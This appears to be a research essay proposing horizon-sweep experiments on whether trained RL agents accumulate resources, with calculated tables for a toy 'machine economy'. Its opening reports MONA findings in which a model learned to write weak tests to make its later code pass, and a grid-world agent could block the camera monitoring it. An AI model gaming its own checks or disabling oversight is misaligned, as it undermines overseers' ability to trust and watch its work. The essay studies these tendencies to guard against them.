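One experiment is a two-step coding task in which a language model writes tests for a program and then writes code that has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning over both steps taught the model to write weak tests, which made the second step easier. MONA prevented this by giving the model no credit in the first step for passing its own tests in the second. The same pattern appeared in a grid world where an agent could block the camera that monitored it.

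Like the forager's wood, a weak test helps the agent earn later reward. This makes MONA the most direct evidence in this section that a trained agent's horizon determines whether it learns to prepare for later reward. It isn't evidence about resources, though, and the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of horizon, because the MONA agent also gets an extra reward from the overseer. A fair sweep would give the same extra reward to agents with long horizons. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from exploiting a flaw in the reward within a single step, which the paper describes as an easier problem to address.

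### Business simulations

Unlike the other experiments, simulated businesses give agents resources to accumulate. In Vending-Bench, from Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine for a fixed simulated period, ordering goods, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Money is the score, so a model that earns more is only doing better at the task. Building up inventory is closer to accumulation in the strict sense, because stored goods bring in nothing until a customer buys them.

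As in other finite episodes, an agent that knows the closing date should stop ordering when new stock would arrive too late to sell. How sharply it should run down its inventory depends on whether the score counts unsold goods.

However, Vending-Bench only tests models that have already been trained. Models that hold different amounts of stock usually differ in size, training data and developer as well as training horizon, so comparing them can't isolate the horizon's effect. Varying the length of the simulation can't replace varying the training horizon, because the simulation's length determines which plan is best, while the model's habits come from earlier training on other tasks, most of which may have lasted only a few turns.

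## How to design a horizon sweep that tests the prediction

None of the sweeps described so far both varied γ and counted a stock that agents build up for later use. The design proposed below would do both. The figures in its tables are calculations for optimal agents, not experimental results.

The sweep has two parts because it tests two claims. The first is that, for a given reward function, agents trained with a longer horizon accumulate more resources wherever doing so increases reward. The second, from Turner and colleagues, concerns most reward functions, so testing it requires many of them.

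### The machine economy

At a random step of each episode, a crate arrives with four blocks of 20 units. From then on, the agent can do one of five things at each step:

- consume a block, for a reward of 20
- swap a block for a machine
- swap a block for a statue
- scrap all its machines, for a reward of 4 each
- wait

The first machine makes 1 unit at every later step, the second 0.5, the third 0.25 and the fourth 0.125. The agent consumes these units as they appear, and statues do nothing.

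The world has only 36 states: one before the crate arrives, and 35 combinations of blocks, machines and statues. Counting each step of a 100-step episode separately gives 3,600 states, so a computer can find the exact optimum by working backwards from the last step.

Every machine costs 20 units but makes half as much as the one before, so the price per unit of output is 20, 40, 80 and 160 for the four machines. In an endless task, an optimal agent buys a machine only if this price is below γ/(1−γ), as in the earlier single-machine case. It buys no machines at γ = 0.9, one at 0.96, two at 0.98, three at 0.99 and four at 0.999, so a sweep over these five values would cross every threshold.

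The statue is a decoy. It costs as much as a machine and no optimal agent buys one, so the number of statues bought measures gathering that has nothing to do with later reward. Statue purchases should also reveal weak learning at high γ. Swapping a block for a statue instead of consuming it lowers the return by 20 units, out of an optimal return of about 70 at γ = 0.9 and about 1,870 at γ = 0.999. An agent whose value estimates are off by a few percent could easily miss the loss at γ = 0.999.

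In a second version of the world, accumulation is unprofitable. Each machine has a 10% chance of breaking after every step, so it makes at most 10 units on average, which is half its price. Optimal agents therefore buy no machines, whatever γ and H are.

### The settings to vary

The sweep varies four settings: the discount factor γ, the episode length H (50 or 100 steps), whether the agent can see how many steps remain, and whether the code treats the time limit as a termination or a truncation. Undiscounted runs (γ = 1) are possible only with termination, because truncation treats the task as endless and the undiscounted return would be infinite.

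The main comparison should leave out runs where the agent sees the remaining steps and the limit is a truncation, though these runs are useful for checking the code. In them, the algorithm bootstraps from a state with zero steps remaining, but no training step ever starts from such a state, so nothing corrects its estimated value. If the agent keeps a separate value for every state and all values start at zero, the truncation acts as a termination. A neural network might instead generalize from states with a few steps remaining.

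The table gives the number of machines an optimal agent buys when the crate arrives at step 0 and H is 100. For the agent that can't see the clock, it gives the fixed plan that is best on average over all the steps at which the crate might arrive.

| γ | Truncation, clock hidden | Termination, clock visible | Termination, clock hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
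| 0.99 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 1 | Undefined | 3 | 2 |

At γ = 0.99 and H = 100, the agent should buy three, two or one machines, depending only on how the code handles the time limit and what the agent observes. The agent that cannot see the clock buys the fewest because the crate arrives with an average of 49.5 steps left. Even at γ = 1, a third machine would make only about 12 units in that time.

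Shortening H to 50 should change nothing under truncation, but under termination with a visible clock, no agent should buy more than two machines. This interaction between H and the type of limit is the most specific prediction in the first part, and a sweep over γ alone would not test it.

### Pairs with the same effective horizon

An agent with γ = 0.99 in an endless task and an undiscounted agent with H = 100 both have a horizon of about 100 steps. If the crate arrives at the start, both should buy three machines. If it arrives later, their purchases should differ.

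| Crate arrives at step | Machines at γ = 0.99, no end | Machines at γ = 1, H = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 |
| 75 | 3 | 1 |
| 90 | 3 | 0 |

The undiscounted agent should also scrap its machines at the last step, while the discounted agent should keep them. An experimenter who always delivered the crate at step 0 and counted only purchases would wrongly conclude that the two kinds of horizon are interchangeable.

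A third agent is worth adding, with γ = 1 and a 1% chance of termination at every step. It has the same expected return as the agent with γ = 0.99, so the two should behave identically wherever the crate arrives. If they don't, the difference comes from learning, perhaps because random endings make the returns noisier.

### Shuffling the rewards

The second part uses a different world, with twelve places where the agent can settle permanently. Two are open from the start. The other ten open only once the agent has assembled a machine, which takes 20 steps and gives no reward. The experimenter randomly assigns each place a different whole-number reward from 1 to 12 per step.

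The optimal choice depends only on which two rewards land in the open places, so there are 66 distinct deals, and an experimenter can train agents on all of them. In *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment*, Schneider, Krug and colleagues (2025) similarly trained agents separately on every possible goal in a grid world, which took 835 runs per algorithm.

With γ = 0.99 and no time limit, a delay of 20 steps multiplies later rewards by 0.82, so a place behind the machine that gives 12 is worth as much as one that gives 9.8 now. The agent should assemble the machine if neither open place gives more than 9, which happens in 36 of the 66 deals.

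| γ, no time limit | Deals in which assembling is optimal | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.96 | 10 | 15% |
| 0.99 | 36 | 55% |
| 0.999 | 55 | 83% |

The table leaves out γ = 0.98 because seven deals there are almost exact ties, and even a good learner could choose either option. Assembling is again optimal for the undiscounted agent with H = 100 in the same 36 deals as for the agent with γ = 0.99.

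Turner and colleagues' Theorem 6.13 implies that at γ = 1 an optimal agent tends to choose one of the ten places behind the machine over the two open ones. Here it does so in 55 of 66 deals. But below γ of about 0.986, settling immediately is optimal in most deals. We can therefore predict how often trained agents should keep their options open at each γ, including values at which they should mostly settle immediately.

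A single reward function can't test the prediction. If the experimenter assigns the reward of 12 to an open place, no agent should assemble the machine. If the rewards of 1 and 2 go in the open places instead, every agent with γ above 0.914 should assemble it. Either result would be correct for that reward function, but neither would show how agents behave under most reward functions.

Turner and colleagues permute rewards over all states, whereas this shuffle is narrower because it leaves the assembly steps at zero. Like their definition of "most", it weights every deal equally, so the share of deals isn't the probability that an agent with a designer's chosen reward would assemble the machine.

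In the basic version, the agent commits to all 20 assembly steps with one action, so random exploration finds the machine easily. In a harder version, it must choose at each step whether to continue. An agent that picks at random among the two open places and assembling would finish a machine about once in 3.5 billion attempts.

### What to measure

The peak stock is the largest number of machines an agent holds, counted separately from statues. Researchers should report it for every run, since an average of 1.5 machines could mean that half the agents bought three and half bought none.

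The purchase threshold is the highest price per unit of output that the agent accepts, and the number of machines shows it directly. Agents that can see the clock also have a second threshold, the fewest remaining steps at which they still buy the first machine. At γ = 1 this second threshold should be 17, because the machine then makes 17 units and brings in 4 more as scrap.

The run-down is the share of machines the agent scraps at the last step. It should be close to 100% for time-aware agents facing a termination and zero for all others.

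The distance from the exact optimum is the agent's return at its own γ divided by the optimal policy's return. At γ = 0.98, an agent that buys no machines gets 70% of the optimal return, and one that buys a third machine gets 93%. This measure separates agents that learned badly from agents that had no reason to accumulate.

### Tuning, scale and experience

Choosing a learning rate that works at γ = 0.99 and using it for every discount factor would favour γ = 0.99. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) varied the settings of three common algorithms and found that nearly all the settings mattered. The worst value of a setting performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. The settings that mattered most differed between environments.

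The learning rate should therefore be tuned separately for each combination of γ, H and time limit, with the same number of trials for each. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) explains why the number has to be equal. The best of many noisy results tends to be too high, and this error grows with the number of settings tried. The paper suggests choosing the settings first, then rerunning them with new random seeds and reporting only the second set of results. Eimer and colleagues also recommend separate seeds for tuning and testing, because the best settings can depend on the seed.

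The tuning should maximize return at the agent's own γ, because tuning for the number of machines would select for the behavior the experiment is meant to test.

Rewards also need rescaling. A steady reward of 1 per step adds up to a discounted total of 10 at γ = 0.9 and 1,000 at γ = 0.999, and a neural network may learn poorly from targets a hundred times as large. Multiplying rewards by 1−γ in the endless task makes both totals 1 without changing the optimal policy. It doesn't make the decision to avoid a statue any easier, since the loss shrinks by the same factor as the total.

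Patterson and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same number of steps rather than the same number of episodes, since agents with longer episodes would otherwise get more experience. But the machine economy has one crate per episode, so over the same number of steps, an agent with H = 50 sees twice as many crates as one with H = 100. The H = 100 agents should therefore have a second run with twice as many steps. If their purchases change, the first run was too short to compare the two horizons.

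When γ is a setting of the agent rather than part of the task, Patterson and colleagues advise scoring agents on undiscounted reward. This puts all the agents on one scale, but the length of the evaluation affects the ranking. With the crate at step 0 and no scrapping, three machines return 192 units over 100 steps and four return 184. Over 1,000 steps, three return 1,767 and four return 1,872. The experiment should report undiscounted returns at both lengths, alongside each agent's discounted return at its own γ.

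### How many seeds

A seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the network's starting weights. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) describes running one algorithm ten times with identical settings and averaging the runs in two groups of five. The two averages could look like the results of different algorithms. Rawat reports that researchers who compared averages from five runs per game on a set of Atari games found false positives more than half of the time.

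Patterson and colleagues conclude that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims and that even thirty can be too few. In one of their examples, about 5% of runs failed badly. At that rate, a set of ten runs would contain no such failures about 60% of the time, compared with 21% for thirty runs and about 5% for sixty. With so few states, sixty seeds per combination should be feasible for simple agents.

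Rawat also describes a popular way to handle outliers, which is to drop the best and worst quarter of runs before averaging. That would be a poor choice here because a rare run in which the agent fills its store with statues, or never buys a machine at γ = 0.999, may be the most informative one in the experiment.

Using the same seeds at every γ could make the comparisons more precise. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested shared seeds in a simulated economy of 100 households, comparing learned government policies with and without a basic income. With 22 shared seeds, the estimated effect on wealth inequality had a 95% interval from −0.052 to −0.027. When Sharma analysed the same 44 runs as if they were independent, the interval ran from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

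The gain from pairing depends on how strongly outcomes are correlated between the two conditions. Sharma mostly found correlations above 0.9, perhaps because each seed led to a similar kind of policy with or without the basic income. Changing γ changes the best plan, so the correlation could be much weaker in a horizon sweep. Pairing doesn't affect precision if the correlation is zero, and reduces it only if the correlation is negative.

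### Starting from an agent that already accumulates

If an agent doesn't buy machines at γ = 0.999, it may never have found out what they are worth, or it may have tried them and failed to learn the difference. Researchers can distinguish these explanations by training a second set of agents that start out buying all four machines or, in the shuffled world, assembling the machine. They could produce this starting policy by training a network to imitate the exact solution for γ = 0.999.

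If the second set keeps its machines and earns a higher return than the first set, which started from scratch, the first set failed to explore. If both sets end up without machines even though the optimal policy buys them, exploration isn't the problem.

Schneider and colleagues provide a rough precedent. They trained agents first to maximise *empowerment*, a measure of how much an agent's actions can influence its future states, and then to reach goals. The pretraining clearly sped up learning for REINFORCE but made no clear difference for PPO. Training agents to accumulate first may therefore help some algorithms more than others, so a sweep with PPO alone could be misleading.

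The start might also be so strong that it leaves agents with a habit training doesn't remove. Running the same start in the world where machines break would check for this, because a working algorithm should learn to stop buying there.

### Training at one length and testing at another

The transfer test trains agents with H = 100 and then runs them for 1,000 steps without further learning. It can show whether an agent has learned what a machine is worth or only how many to buy in episodes of the length it trained on.

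The fourth machine is the useful test case because, at γ = 1, it is worth buying only if at least 129 steps remain, which never happens in a 100-step episode. A time-aware agent trained at γ = 1 should therefore buy three machines in training. If it buys a fourth in the longer test, it has learned how a machine's value depends on the time left and has applied that rule beyond its training experience. If it buys three again, it is repeating its training behaviour.

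An agent trained at γ = 0.99 with truncation should buy three machines at both episode lengths, because its objective doesn't include the time limit. An undiscounted agent trained with termination that can't observe the clock should buy two at both lengths.

The machine economy should show the agent the number of steps remaining. Pardo and colleagues instead rescaled the remaining time to run from −1 to 1. On that scale, an agent 500 steps from the end of the long test would see about the same value as an agent 50 steps from the end in training. A second version of the test could hold the clock at 99 throughout, in which case the agent should never scrap its machines.

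There is little theory to predict the result for the fourth machine. The proof by Myers and colleagues concerns reaching distant goals, not choosing between consuming and investing. It requires that the agent has mastered short trips everywhere. The nearest equivalent here would be to start some training episodes with four machines already in place.

### What each outcome would imply

| Result | Implication |
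|---|---|
| Machines rise with γ as predicted, with no statues and no purchases where machines break | The prediction holds for a fixed reward |
| Machines rise with γ even where they break | Refutes the claim that agents buy because it pays |
| Statues rise along with machines | Agents can't tell useful stocks from useless ones, so the machine count overstates the effect of patience |
| No rise from scratch, but agents that start with machines keep them and earn more | Failed exploration |
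| No rise from either start | Refutes the prediction for that algorithm and amount of training |
| Machines rise up to γ = 0.99 and fall at 0.999, with returns far below the optimum | Learning breaks down at long horizons |
| Under truncation, agents with H = 50 buy fewer machines than agents with H = 100 | Bootstrapping is inaccurate, or the code mislabels the limit |
| Agents assemble the machine in about 0, 10, 36 and 55 deals as γ rises | Trained agents show the tendency that the theorems describe |
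| Agents assemble it in most deals at γ = 0.9 | Something other than the horizon drives the choice |
| Agents assemble it in fewer than half of the deals at γ = 0.999, from either start | Refutes the claim that the tendency carries over to trained agents |

None of these results could contradict the theorems themselves, only the expectation that trained agents behave like optimal ones.

A defender of the prediction can always dispute the two "refutes" entries about a missing effect by asking for more training, so the experimenter should fix the number of steps and the tuning budget in advance. A reasonable rule would be that the prediction fails if, after tuning and with paired seeds, fewer than half of the agents buy more machines at γ = 0.999 than at γ = 0.96. This rule is lenient toward the prediction, because the optimal difference is three machines and any increase counts.

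A result can also support the first claim and refute the second. For example, agents might buy machines as predicted under the single reward, where the benefit starts at the next step, but fail to assemble one in the shuffled world, where the benefit starts 20 steps later.

### A language-model version

Researchers could write the machine economy as a text game in which each turn is one step. Most of the logic would still apply, but several parts of the design would have to change.

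Shorter episodes need lower machine prices. Under a limit of 10 turns, a machine that costs 20 units and makes 1 per turn never earns back its price, even at γ = 1, because its output and scrap value come to at most 13 units. At the same γ, a machine that costs 5 units and has no scrap value makes a profit if at least six turns follow. The experimenter also needs an algorithm that computes a return for each turn, which GRPO doesn't do because it uses a single score per attempt. Truncation requires an estimate of future value, which many language-model training setups lack, so a first version could treat every turn limit as a termination and vary only γ and the number of turns.

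The larger difference is that a language model has already been trained on text about machines, savings and investment. It may buy machines at every γ because that text presents buying them as sensible. Invented names for the machine and the statue would weaken this effect. The experimenter should also measure how many of each the model buys before the new training starts. A model that already buys machines resembles the agents that start out accumulating, and the clearer test for it is whether training at a low γ makes it stop.

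Shuffled rewards raise a similar problem. If the prompt states the reward at each place, one model can play all 66 reward assignments, but the experiment then tests whether it can plan from a description. Testing what training on a reward produces requires the model to discover the rewards by playing, with a separate training run for each assignment. That would take a lot of compute, so a random sample of the assignments may have to suffice.

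A horizon sweep needs several training seeds per condition because it measures differences between training runs, even though training one model per condition and testing it on many prompts would cost less. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) treats the training seed as the unit of replication and notes that 200 test questions don't amount to 200 independent seeds. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) does the same and recommends starting all conditions for a given seed from the same saved model, and choosing settings and stopping rules before looking at the final results. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for some measurements, when the variation within one run is small enough to bound the error, but not for differences between training runs.

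Even five paired seeds would be too few to reach p < 0.05 in the kind of test that *Probe with Participation Trophies* uses, which compares the observed differences with those from every possible reversal of their signs. Five pairs have 32 such patterns, so if all five differences point the same way, the two-sided p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625. Six pairs could reach 0.031. With a limited budget, running the shortest and longest horizons with many seeds would be better than running every value of γ with three.
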